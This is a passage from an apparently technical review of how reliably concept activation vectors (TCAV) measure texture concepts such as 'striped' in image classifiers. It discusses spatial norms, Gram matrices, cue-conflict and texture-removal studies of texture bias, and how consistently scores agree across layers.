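The proof assumes that when an image is shifted, whatever leaves one side comes back on the other. Farrell and colleagues modified a small trained network, VGG-11, so that its filters wrap around the image edges, and the share of random labellings that a logistic regression could separate matched their formula. Without the modification, the share was different but still grew with the number of channels.

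Ordinary networks pad the borders of a picture with zeros, which lets some channels detect the border. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge found this by accident in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). They generated new pictures from statistics that contain no positions, yet a yellow box near the bottom left of one source picture reappeared near the bottom left of the generated ones. Some channels in their network, VGG-19, responded strongly only along the borders of the picture.

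### Spatial norms

To see which positions a flattened CAV relies on, Nicolson and colleagues, in *Explaining Explainability*, fold its weights back into a grid and compute the length of the list of channel weights at each position:

*n*(*p*) = √(Σ over channels *c* of *v*(*p*, *c*)²)

A CAV's spatial norms are the lengths of the parts of the vector at each position in the activation grid. A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity, whatever the gradient is there. In a 7 by 7 grid, a CAV of length 1 that spreads its weight evenly has a norm of 1/7 at every position.

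To test whether the norms depend on where the concept appears in the images, the researchers made two altered versions of their striped concept images for the ImageNet network. They greyed out the middle of the pictures for a "striped edges" CAV and the edges for a "striped middle" CAV. Each CAV had its largest norms roughly where the stripes remained. Ordinary striped pictures, which have stripes everywhere, gave uniform norms. In the melanoma study, the norms for all the clinical features peaked in the centre because the lesion is in the centre of the photographs.

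The uniform result is an average over many CAVs, each trained against a different set of random photographs. The individual "striped" CAVs were patchy, and the patches moved when the set of photographs changed. This may do little harm to a TCAV score averaged over many runs, but anyone who uses a single CAV, for instance to edit a network, is left with that CAV's patches.

Uniform norms also don't guarantee that a CAV responds the same way at every position. For example, a CAV over two channels could have weights (1, 0) at one position and (0, 1) at another. Both norms are 1, but the CAV responds to a different channel at each position. A stricter check would compare the directions of the weight vectors across positions as well as their norms.

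A concept's position in the image can change its TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on their synthetic Elements pictures, with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". The TCAV score for that class was high with a CAV trained on stripes on the left, but often no different from chance with one trained on stripes on the right. This was correct, since the class depends on location. For ImageNet, they show selected cases, including the class "anemone fish", in which the scores for the "edges" and "middle" versions of a concept fall on opposite sides of neutral. They also found location-dependent scores in a vision transformer, which does not rely on sliding filters, although the differences were smaller.

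For textures from DTD, position mostly adds noise, because the frame-filling photographs that cause the close-up confound also show the pattern at every position. Position is more likely to tilt the CAV systematically when an analyst collects images of striped shirts or striped animals, which photographers usually place in the middle.

### Textures with the same averages

Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited images. Many textures contain the same elements and differ in which elements occur together. A wire mesh has horizontal and vertical lines that cross, while a basket weave has patches of horizontal strips next to patches of vertical ones. A channel that responds to horizontal lines could have the same average activation on both textures, and so could a channel that responds to vertical lines.

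The smallest version of the problem has two channels, A and B, and four positions. The channels are active at the same positions in texture 1 and at different positions in texture 2.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture 1, channel A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Texture 1, channel B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Texture 1, A × B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
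| Texture 2, channel A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Texture 2, channel B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Texture 2, A × B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average product A × B distinguishes the textures, but a linear classifier can't compute products, only a weighted sum of the eight activations. Since a texture can start anywhere, each one also occurs shifted by one position, which gives four pictures. The two textures have identical channel means, so by the argument about shifts, no linear classifier can classify all four pictures correctly.

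A linear classifier can still get three of the four images right. Suppose it predicts "texture 1" whenever A and B are both active at position 1. This rule is linear because it only requires the sum of the two activations to exceed 1.5. It correctly classifies texture 1 in its original position and both versions of texture 2, but misses the shifted version of texture 1. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, even though it checks only one position in the image. A flattened CAV for a real texture could reach a respectable accuracy in the same way.

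A difference-of-means CAV does worse. If the training set contains all the shifted copies, the two averages are equal and the CAV is zero. With a random sample of copies, the CAV isn't exactly zero, but its direction comes entirely from chance. The underlying problem is that the change needed to turn texture 2 into texture 1 depends on the picture, whereas a CAV applies the same change to every picture. In the table, channel B's activity would have to move from positions 2 and 4 to positions 1 and 3. In the picture shifted by one position, it would have to move the opposite way.

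### Texture models built on correlations

All of this is derivation from an invented example, but researchers who model textures have long relied on the kind of information that the example hides from a linear classifier. The psychologist Béla Julesz proposed that people perceive textures through local correlations between visual features. Gatys and colleagues applied the idea to a trained network. For each layer they calculate, for every pair of channels *i* and *j*,

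*G*(*i*, *j*) = Σ over positions *p* of *a*(*p*, *i*) × *a*(*p*, *j*)

The table of these numbers is the layer's Gram matrix. In the example, the entry for channels A and B is 2 for texture 1 and 0 for texture 2.

To show that Gram matrices capture a texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a photograph. When they matched the matrices from several layers, the results were almost indistinguishable from many natural textures. The method failed with some very regular textures, such as brick walls, and when the network had random weights.

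One result in "Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks" counts against a strong reading of the co-occurrence argument. The full model used about 852,000 numbers per texture. Matching only the average activation of each channel in five layers, 1,024 numbers in all, produced less faithful pictures, but the paper still describes them as "interesting textures". Channel averages evidently carry a good deal of information about a texture, and they are exactly the information that a position-independent linear classifier can use. However, a CAV has only one layer's averages, while the experiment combined five.

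Textures also differ in how much co-occurrence matters. A standard test is to scramble an image's phases, which keeps the amount of detail at each scale and orientation but destroys the alignment that produces edges and corners. *Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model* (2020) used photographs of 11 materials to compare a model trained on natural images with one trained on scrambled images. The model trained on natural images recognised most of the materials better. Scrambling destroyed the detail that makes aluminium foil recognisable but made little difference for wood, which looks much the same afterwards.

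Bold stripes are probably more like wood than foil. They have a dominant orientation, so any channel that responds to parallel edges will have a high average activation, which is enough for a linear classifier. If so, the zebra example tests TCAV on one of the textures that suit it best.

Even the products in a Gram matrix cannot distinguish some other patterns. Suppose a channel has the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) for a broad stripe and (1, 0, 1, 0) for narrow ones. The average and the average square are 0.5 in both cases. The textures differ only in how often neighbouring positions are active together. In line with this, *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018) found that images generated from Gram matrices lost long-range structure, and that correlation matrices designed to capture this structure preserved it.

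Gram matrices don't sort textures the way people do. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) computed them for every DTD picture in five layers of 12 networks. It then grouped the pictures into 47 clusters by similarity, without using the labels, and measured how much information a picture's cluster gives about its texture word. A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits. The best result was about 2.7 bits, roughly as informative as narrowing the 47 words down to seven.

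That result suggests that an English texture word covers several different patterns of correlation, which makes a single direction for the word less plausible. The correlations may still contain the remaining information, because clustering weights every entry of the matrix equally, whereas a classifier trained on the labels could learn which entries are useful. Many DTD pictures also fit several words.

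Basu, Karki and colleagues made an older and more pessimistic argument in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Neural Networks for Texture Classification* (2016). They estimated the smallest number of variables needed to describe collections of pictures. Six texture collections needed between 30 and 54, compared with 10 to 17 for three collections of digits and objects. When they replaced the pixels with statistics on how often pairs of brightness levels occur together, the texture collections needed only about four. Some of that drop is automatic, because a short list of statistics can't vary in many ways. The measurements also concern pixels. Their conclusion that deep networks need help from such hand-made statistics is hard to reconcile with the textures that Gatys and colleagues generated from an ordinary object classifier.

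### How much of the picture a texture covers

An object is usually either present or absent, but a texture can fill any share of a picture. If stripes cover a share *q* of the positions and ordinary background covers the rest, each channel's average is

*q* × (average within the stripes) + (1 − *q*) × (average within the background)

The picture's value along a "striped" CAV that weights all positions equally therefore rises in proportion to *q*. Suppose that background alone has a value of 0, a frame full of bold stripes 1, and a frame full of faintly ruled paper 0.4. A photograph in which a zebra covers 30 per cent of the frame then has a value of 0.3, less than the ruled paper. The value alone can't distinguish a small area of the right texture from a large area of a similar one. Training a classifier on DTD's pictures does little to separate the two cases, because nearly all its positive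 examples have a *q* close to 1.

The TCAV score depends only on the effect of moving along the CAV, not on a picture's value along it. Coverage still matters, because moving along a CAV that weights stripes at every position adds them everywhere, including the sky and the grass. Suppose a photograph has four positions, one on the zebra and three on the background, and the CAV gives stripes a weight of 0.5 at each. If stripes raise the zebra logit at a rate of 3 on the animal and lower it at a rate of 1.2 at each background position, the conceptual sensitivity is 0.5 × (3 − 3 × 1.2) = −0.3. The photograph therefore counts against stripes, even though stripes on the animal raise the zebra logit.

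Such cancellation can occur only at a layer where the gradient differs between positions, which rules out the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Pahde and colleagues measured it for bird wings in VGG16, but for textures it has only been derived. An analyst could look for it by calculating each position's contribution to the sensitivity separately and comparing the animal with its surroundings.

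Labels that record an amount would give the fitting procedure more information than labels that record only presence or absence. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) replaces the yes-or-no classifier with a linear regression. It measures a property such as a texture statistic in each patch of tissue, fits a direction that predicts the measurement, and computes how a tumour classifier's output changes along that direction. With photographs of surfaces, the same method could fit one direction to the share of the frame that a pattern covers and another to its contrast or spacing.

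### What later layers can read

The co-occurrence argument applies to one layer at a time. Between layers, a network combines channels and passes the results through a rectifier, which is enough to solve the four-position example. A filter in the next layer could compute A + B − 1 at each position, giving 1, −1, 1, −1 for texture 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0 for texture 2. The averages are still equal, but after the rectifier sets the negative results to zero, texture 1 averages 0.5 and texture 2 averages 0. A linear classifier in that layer can then separate the textures in any position.

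Measurements in a real network show something similar. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, used 225 synthetic images from 15 texture families and noise images made by scrambling their phases. For each unit in a variant of AlexNet, they subtracted the response to noise from the response to texture, then divided the result by the sum of the two responses. The average was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. A value of 0.18 means the response to texture is about 44 per cent stronger than the response to noise.

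The change came mostly from training. With random weights in the second layer, that layer's value fell to 0.05, and with random weights in both layers it was 0.01. Values near zero in the first layer could hide channels that differ in opposite directions, so they don't prove that a linear classifier would fail there. But Gatys and colleagues saw the same progression in their generated pictures, which looked much like scrambled noise when only the lowest layer was matched and became more natural as higher layers were added. De Paolis and colleagues' clusters also agreed better with DTD's words in deeper layers.

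The layer in which a texture becomes readable may depend on how the network was trained. According to Cheng and colleagues, a network can encode the same texture either as many small repeated patterns or as a few larger patches. They trained networks with and without noise added to the pictures and compared the scales at which pixels interacted. The noise changed these scales more in networks trained on textures than in networks trained on objects. The texture and object pictures also differed in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence about textures themselves. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a layer that worked for "veined" in one network will work in another.

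A single linear direction can clearly detect stripes, with accuracies of over 96 per cent in ResNet-50. However, Nicolson and colleagues tested only layers in the later half of the network, after several rounds of non-linear processing. A direction with that accuracy could also encode line patterns in general, the area a pattern covers, or close-up framing. The TCAV score labelled "striped" would then reflect the combined effect of stripes and these other features.

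A harder test would be to train a separate classifier at each layer to distinguish similar textures, such as DTD's "meshed" and "woven", using randomly shifted images. If co-occurrence separates the two textures, accuracy should be poor in the first layers and rise with depth, and phase-scrambling the images should remove most of that gain.

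## How much image classifiers rely on texture

A low TCAV score for a texture may mean either that the network makes little use of the texture or that TCAV missed the texture's influence. Telling these apart requires evidence that doesn't depend on a CAV. Researchers have published such evidence since 2018 but disagree about what it means.

### Cat shapes with elephant skin

The best-known test comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who made pictures in which shape and texture point to different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories, such as "cat", "elephant" and "clock", and 48 texture pictures, such as elephant skin. They used only pictures that all four networks they tested classified correctly. They then made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, including a cat covered in elephant skin, using style transfer, which keeps the contours of one picture while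 imitating the Gram matrices of another.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and picked one of the 16 categories. The percentages in the table count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have a strong texture bias, which they traced to the training images rather than the architecture. When they retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with each photograph redone in the style of a random painting, the share of answers based on shape rather than texture rose from 22 to 81 per cent.

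They also tested BagNets, networks that see a picture only as a collection of small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. When they trained and tested the same BagNet on the painted pictures, the figure was 10 per cent. A network can therefore classify much of ImageNet without seeing an outline, although that doesn't prove that an ordinary network does so.

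### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Style transfer covers the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. Burgert and colleagues point out that this favours texture in any network that adds up local evidence across positions. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did when the background texture was left in. The human shape score may also be too high, because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories' silhouettes.

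In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object to the scoring. A network that recognises the shape in 8 per cent of the images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same shape score as one that manages 80 and 20 per cent. When convolutional networks could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, their recognition rates on the cue-conflict images were low: 4 per cent for shape and 21 per cent for texture. People also had trouble, especially with the textures. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, participants reached 0.73 when naming the shapes and 0.29 when naming the textures.

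Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures, drawn from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. The score depends on how high the correct class ranks among the network's guesses. On this test, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original images. They chose the categories so that each cue would be easy to recognise, which pushes the result towards balance. The result is therefore good evidence that the 0.77 depends heavily on the pictures used, but weaker evidence that the network has no preference between shape and texture.

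### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of feature at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They tested networks on 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories, and twenty people did the same task. They disrupted the overall outline by shuffling the squares of a three-by-three grid, and local shape by shuffling the six-by-six grid described earlier. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change.

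| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision Transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Removing fine texture cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, and shuffling small squares of the image cut it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

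The comparison is uneven, though. By the researchers' own measures, the six-by-six shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape, while the filter left 52 per cent of the texture. Shuffling also adds artificial lines where the squares meet. When the researchers drew those lines on intact pictures, using an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 7 per cent when the squares were shuffled. The lines could therefore explain up to half of the loss.

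The choice of photographs also affects the result. Most of the 800 were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and a confident prediction can stay correct even when the image is somewhat degraded. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the analysis for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, smoothing the texture left 62 per cent of the accuracy on average, compared with 80 per cent for the 800 photographs, partly because the 1,000 classes include many similar animals. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88 per cent of the classes, but losing over a third of the accuracy suggests that texture matters too.

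How much a network relies on texture also depends on its task. When the filter removed texture, networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs lost much more accuracy than networks trained on everyday objects, perhaps because classes such as farmland look like textures from above.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Putting two cues in conflict shows which one influences the network more, while removing a cue shows whether the network can still classify images without it. The two tests could therefore give opposite results for the same network, even with perfect images.

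Suppose a network computes each class's logit by adding evidence from shape and texture. A cat's shape adds 4 to the cat logit and its fur adds 6, and an elephant's shape and skin add the same amounts to the elephant logit. An image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin then has a cat logit of 4 and an elephant logit of 6, so the network classifies it as an elephant. An ordinary cat photograph has a cat logit of 10. Removing the fur texture lowers that to 4, but the network still classifies the image as a cat if the next highest logit is 3. This network would count as texture-biased in a cue-conflict test, even though a removal test would show that it can recognize the cat without texture.

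Conversely, a classifier can favor shape over texture when the two conflict, yet still need stripes to tell a zebra from a horse. Suppose a horse-like body adds 8 to both the zebra and horse logits, stripes add 2 to the zebra logit, a brown coat adds 2 to the horse logit, and a car's shape adds 8 to the car logit. The classifier then labels a striped car as a car, by 8 to 2. But if the stripes are removed from a zebra, the zebra and horse logits tie at 8.

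In both networks, more of the right texture raises the class logit, so an accurate CAV would have a positive sensitivity. A texture can therefore have a high TCAV score even if the network classifies every cue-conflict image by its shape, or if removing the texture doesn't reduce accuracy. The removal test disagrees less with TCAV if the experimenter records logits instead of accuracy, because removing the texture lowers the cat logit from 10 to 4 without changing the answer.

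### Showing a network nothing but texture

Another approach is to show a classifier pictures of texture alone and record how it labels them. *Explorations in Texture Learning* (Hoak and McDaniel, 2024) did this with the DTD photographs. The table gives ResNet-50's three most common labels for some of the DTD textures, in per cent.

| DTD word | Most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | honeycomb 73.1 | chain mail 7.1 | velvet 2.7 |
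| Striped | zebra 38.1 | tiger 16.9 | velvet 9.3 |
| Dotted | bib 24.8 | shower curtain 14.8 | wallet 9.7 |
| Zigzagged | maze 15.3 | envelope 13.1 | quilt 11.5 |
| Scaly | honeycomb 13.5 | tile roof 7.1 | wool 6.1 |

A larger network, ResNet-152, classified 42.6 per cent of the striped pictures as zebras. The three common answers for dotted pictures are all things with printed dots, which agrees with the low TCAV score for DTD's "dotted" and the class "dalmatian". Hoak and McDaniel easily found several bibs with dots among some of ImageNet's training photographs. No fish or reptile appears among the top answers for "scaly".

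These figures show how the network responds to a texture when no object is present, and it has to choose one of its 1,000 classes even when none fits. "Velvet" is among the top three answers for many unrelated texture words, including "wrinkled", "marbled" and "grooved", which suggests that the network defaults to it for close-ups of a surface. Some of the striped pictures may show zebra hide, so an analyst should check for that before treating the 38 per cent figure as a response to stripes in general.

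Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, extended the approach to 362,880 generated pictures of 56 textures. Their texture association value for a texture *t* and a class *k* is

TAV(*t*, *k*) = P(*k* | *t*) × (1 − *H*(*t*)) × P(*t* | *k*) × (1 − *H*(*k*))

Here P(*k* | *t*) is the share of pictures of the texture that the network assigns to the class, and P(*t* | *k*) is the share of all texture pictures assigned to the class that show this texture. The entropy *H*(*t*) grows as the network spreads pictures of the texture over more classes, and the entropy *H*(*k*) grows as the pictures assigned to the class show more kinds of texture. The formula makes sense only if both entropies run from 0 to 1. If the network assigns 400 of 1,000 striped pictures to "zebra", along with 100 pictures of other textures, the two shares are 0.4 and 0.8. With entropies of 0.5 and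 0.25, the value is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.12.

ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of the texture pictures, about 7 per cent, with over 96 per cent confidence. Texture alone is evidently sometimes enough for a confident classification.

The method is much less convincing in the second half of the study, which concerns real photographs. Hoak and colleagues decide which texture a photograph contains by comparing the network's 1,000 class probabilities for the photograph with each texture's 1,000 association values and choosing the closest match. They find that accuracy is up to 66 percentage points higher for photographs with the most common texture of their class than for the rest.

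This method infers each photograph's texture from the network's output. If the network misclassifies a lizard as a honeycomb, its output resembles the values for "honeycombed", so the method assigns that texture regardless of how the lizard's skin looks. Correctly classified lizards have similar outputs, so the method tends to assign them the same texture and to assign misclassified lizards other textures. The accuracy gap would appear even if the network had not used texture to classify any of the photographs.

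The same problem affects Hoak and colleagues' explanation of ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that networks confidently misclassify. They report that over 90 per cent of the photographs contain a texture other than the usual one for their true class, and conclude that texture bias causes the errors. But ResNet-50 classifies none of the photographs correctly, so its outputs were bound to match the wrong textures.

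Ten graduate students checked the texture labels by choosing between the assigned texture and three random ones for each picture. They chose the assigned texture for 61 per cent of the pictures, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Agreement was above 90 per cent for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13 per cent for "cobwebbed". The instructions told the students to use other information in the picture if no texture seemed to fit, so they may sometimes have matched the word to the object. The accuracy comparison would be worth repeating with labels from people or from a separate texture classifier.

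### Newer networks

Most TCAV studies use networks like those Geirhos and colleagues tested, and their results may not carry over to current models. In the removal test, CLIP came closest to people on outline, local shape and texture, and only EfficientNet, a convolutional network, came closer on colour. Modern training also greatly reduced ResNet-50's dependence on local shape without changing its architecture.

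Kim, Lee and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled pictures. All six models favoured shape on the new benchmark. On the original cue-conflict images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models showed a statistically significant preference.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether recent transformers separate an object from its background by shape. In several of them, replacing the textures with random ones did not change how well a probe could find the object. The paper doesn't rule out that the models also use texture, and finding an object is a different task from naming it.

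Unlike some other recent work, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders still mostly followed texture when tested on cue-conflict pictures based on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Guidance from language during training made them rely more on shape. These pictures may share the weaknesses of the original cue-conflict pictures, but the pattern fits the results for CLIP. How much a classifier relies on texture seems to depend on its training at least as much as on whether it is convolutional, so an analyst can't infer a particular network's reliance on texture from its architecture alone.

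### Stripes and zebras

An average over many classes is a poor guide to a single pair such as "striped" and "zebra". The cue-conflict images don't test this pair directly, because "zebra" isn't one of their 16 categories. Burgert and colleagues analysed all 1,000 classes and list "zebra" among the exceptions with unusually low reliance on local shape, alongside "corn", "spider's web" and "stone wall". Shuffling squares about 37 pixels wide leaves many pieces of stripe intact, so the result suggests that the basic ResNet-50 can recognise a zebra largely by its coat. Hoak and McDaniel's figure of 38 per cent also supports this.

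If a network classifies over a third of the striped concept photographs as zebras, then a CAV that separates those photographs from random ones near the end of the network probably points partly towards "zebra" itself. A high TCAV score would then be less surprising than it seems.

Neither result shows how the zebra logit changes when a zebra in an ordinary scene loses its stripes. The bilateral filter probably leaves much of the pattern intact, because broad black and white stripes have strong edges. The edited photographs that Astolfi and colleagues used come closest. A more careful test would give the same animals plain, dotted and striped coats, keep the outline and background fixed, and record the logits for each version. Repeating this for many pairs of texture and class would show whether TCAV's scores are low where the texture has little effect. The test should also record the horse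 logit, because a zebra without stripes looks much like a horse, and the probability of "zebra" could fall just because the horse logit rises.

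## What TCAV reports for texture concepts

The zebra result is still the best evidence that TCAV can work for a texture. Kim and colleagues tested "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" at every layer of GoogLeNet and at three late layers of Inception-v3. "Striped" was the most important of the three for "zebra" wherever the CAVs passed the significance test. The test removed some high scores for "dotted" at mixed4a, the third of GoogLeNet's nine main blocks.

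Stripes already influenced the zebra scores in GoogLeNet's earlier layers, while the link that Kim and colleagues found between ping-pong balls and a racial group grew stronger towards the output. This fits the usual view that early layers detect simple patterns and later layers combine them into objects.

### A contest that one texture has to win

The zebra scores come from relative CAVs, which contrast each texture with the other two, and this limits what a first place can show. Suppose the three concept sets are the same size and the analyst uses difference-of-means CAVs. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the average activations for the three textures, the CAVs before scaling to length 1 are

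*m*₁ − (*m*₂ + *m*₃)/2, *m*₂ − (*m*₁ + *m*₃)/2 and *m*₃ − (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2

These three directions add up to zero, so any image's sensitivities along them do too. Unless all three sensitivities are exactly zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative. Each photograph therefore counts in favour of one or two of the textures, and the three TCAV scores add up to between 1 and 2. Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers instead of subtracting averages, so this rule holds only approximately for their scores.

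When textures are compared only with each other, one will score highest even for a class that barely depends on texture. In the Captum tutorial, "striped" also scored highly for zebras against random photographs, which is evidence that the zebra class does depend on texture.

The other texture tests by Kim and colleagues have no such backing. In their appendix, they compare "lacelike", "honeycombed" and "bumpy" for the classes "golf ball" and "cucumber" in both networks, but they present the results as bar charts without discussing them. If these scores are relative, as the main results are, a high bar for "honeycombed" would mean that a honeycomb pattern suits a golf ball better than lace or bumps do, but not that the dimples matter to the network at all. The cucumber scores are also hard to check because nobody knows which texture should score highest, whereas a low score for stripes on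 the zebra class would be an obvious problem.

A small experiment in the same appendix gives some evidence that the "striped" score depends on the picture as well as the label "zebra". Kim and colleagues altered a picture of random noise and a photograph of something else until the network classified both as zebras, with 100 and 99 per cent confidence. The TCAV scores for these false zebras were distributed differently from those for real ones. However, any large change in a picture's activations can change the gradients, so the missing stripes may not explain the difference.

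### Fur, fins and tails

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) make the clearest statement that late layers handle textures poorly. They adapted VGG16, ResNet18 and AlexNet to 20 ImageNet classes and trained CAVs for three concepts: sharks' fins, cats' tails and cats' fur. They then ranked test pictures by how well they matched each CAV and measured recall, the share of relevant pictures that the CAV retrieved. The relevant pictures came from two shark classes for fins, and from the classes "Egyptian cat" and "tiger cat" for both tails and fur.

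The figures below are percentages averaged over 50 random seeds. The adversarial method first changes each input slightly to raise the score of the network's predicted class, which moves the concept examples away from the negatives. The orthogonal version also draws the negatives from directions at right angles to the concept's activations.

| Network | Method | Fins | Tail | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
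| VGG16 | Plain CAV | 18.35 | 51.92 | 42.92 |
| | Adversarial | 76.83 | 80.60 | 56.36 |
| | Adversarial, orthogonal | 79.66 | 67.08 | 50.96 |
| ResNet18 | Plain CAV | 43.89 | 67.26 | 56.11 |
| | Adversarial | 62.34 | 77.11 | 71.83 |
| | Adversarial, orthogonal | 66.51 | 72.87 | 76.92 |
| AlexNet | Plain CAV | 36.87 | 41.79 | 42.92 |
| | Adversarial | 64.72 | 60.06 | 56.36 |
| | Adversarial, orthogonal | 65.56 | 47.31 | 50.96 |

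Soni and colleagues observe lower recall for fur than for tails. They hypothesise that the layer they tested, which they call the bottleneck, is less sensitive to textures such as fur than to shapes such as fins and tails.

The researchers' own figures don't support the idea that a layer is simply less sensitive to texture. If it were, the order of the concepts shouldn't depend so much on how they fitted the CAV. With plain CAVs, fur scores higher than fins in all three networks, and slightly higher than tails in AlexNet. With the adversarial method, fur scores lower than fins in VGG16 and AlexNet but not in ResNet18. With the orthogonal version, fur scores highest in ResNet18.

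The fur results for VGG16 and AlexNet are identical in every entry, including the standard deviations, minimums and maximums. Two different networks are very unlikely to produce 12 identical figures over 50 seeds, so one column is probably a copy of the other. Only ResNet18's fur results are not in doubt, and in that network, with plain CAVs, the texture ranks between the two shapes.

Tails score 11 points higher than fur in ResNet18. That gap is more than three standard errors, given the spread across seeds, so an unlucky draw of negatives probably doesn't explain it. But every seed used the same kind of concept pictures, and a different collection of fur or tail photographs might reverse the order. With only one texture and two shapes, we can't tell whether the gap reflects a general difference between textures and shapes or just a difference between these particular concepts.

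The recall measure also has problems. It counts any picture from a cat class as a success for "tail", even if the tail isn't visible, so a CAV that had learned to recognise cats would score very well. Soni and colleagues mention that 12 of the 50 validation pictures for "tiger cat" show tigers. They also used random noise as the negative examples, so part of each CAV may just separate photographs from noise. Most importantly, recall measures how well a CAV retrieves pictures. A CAV that retrieves few cats could still point in a direction that reliably raises the cat logit, which is what a TCAV score measures.

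### Stripes at different depths

A more serious concern for textures is that TCAV's result can depend on the layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues computed scores for "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At layer4.1, the last layer they tested, stripes seemed to raise the model's output for both "tiger" and "leopard". At earlier layers, there was no sign that either class was sensitive to stripes, although linear classifiers easily recognised striped pictures at every layer tested.

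The tiger result is plausible, but the leopard result is surprising because leopards have spots, not stripes. The network may treat any bold pattern on fur as evidence for a big cat, in which case the leopard score is correct. Alternatively, the CAV at that depth may represent "patterned animal" instead of stripes. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but Hoak and McDaniel's finding that a ResNet-50 classifies many of DTD's striped photographs as zebras or tigers makes the second plausible.

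Some disagreement between layers is unavoidable because a CAV is specific to its layer. Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding one CAV to an earlier layer can have the same effect as adding another to a later layer, for every input, only if the calculation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly along the first CAV. A network is unlikely to learn such a calculation.

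A single rectifier shows the problem. Suppose the CAV adds 2 to a unit's activation. In a picture where the unit starts at 3, the rectifier's output rises from 3 to 5. In a picture where it starts at −1, the output rises from 0 to 1. The output rises by 2 in one picture and 1 in the other, so no fixed vector in the next layer can match both.

An exact match is a much stricter standard than an analyst needs, however. Two layers can respond differently to a CAV and still agree on whether a concept favours a class. To measure this weaker kind of agreement, Nicolson and colleagues took the significant TCAV scores for each pair of concept and class and calculated

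consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above neutral) − 1|

The consistency score is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of neutral and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.868 for ImageNet, over 96 pairs and eight layers, and 0.841 for the synthetic Elements dataset, over 690 pairs. The ImageNet average means that about 93 per cent of a typical pair's layers are on the same side. Eight independent coin tosses would average about 0.27, so the layers agree far more often than they would by chance. Even so, 13 of the 96 ImageNet pairs scored below 0.5.

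The measure misses the kind of change seen with the tiger. It uses only significant scores, so it can leave out layers where the concept has no significant effect. A concept that matters at only one layer can therefore look perfectly consistent. The measure also treats scores of 0.55 and 0.99 as full agreement.

Only three of the 16 ImageNet concepts were textures ("striped", "polka" and "meshed"), and Nicolson and colleagues don't report consistency separately for these three. The contradictions they describe elsewhere concern shapes and objects, which shows that layers can disagree about these too. In Elements, the shape "cross" counted for the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the photograph counted for malignancy at layer3.4 and against it at layer4.2. The second example is weaker than it looks, because each individual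 CAV must score exactly 0 or 1 at layer4.2.

### Two accounts of agreement between layers

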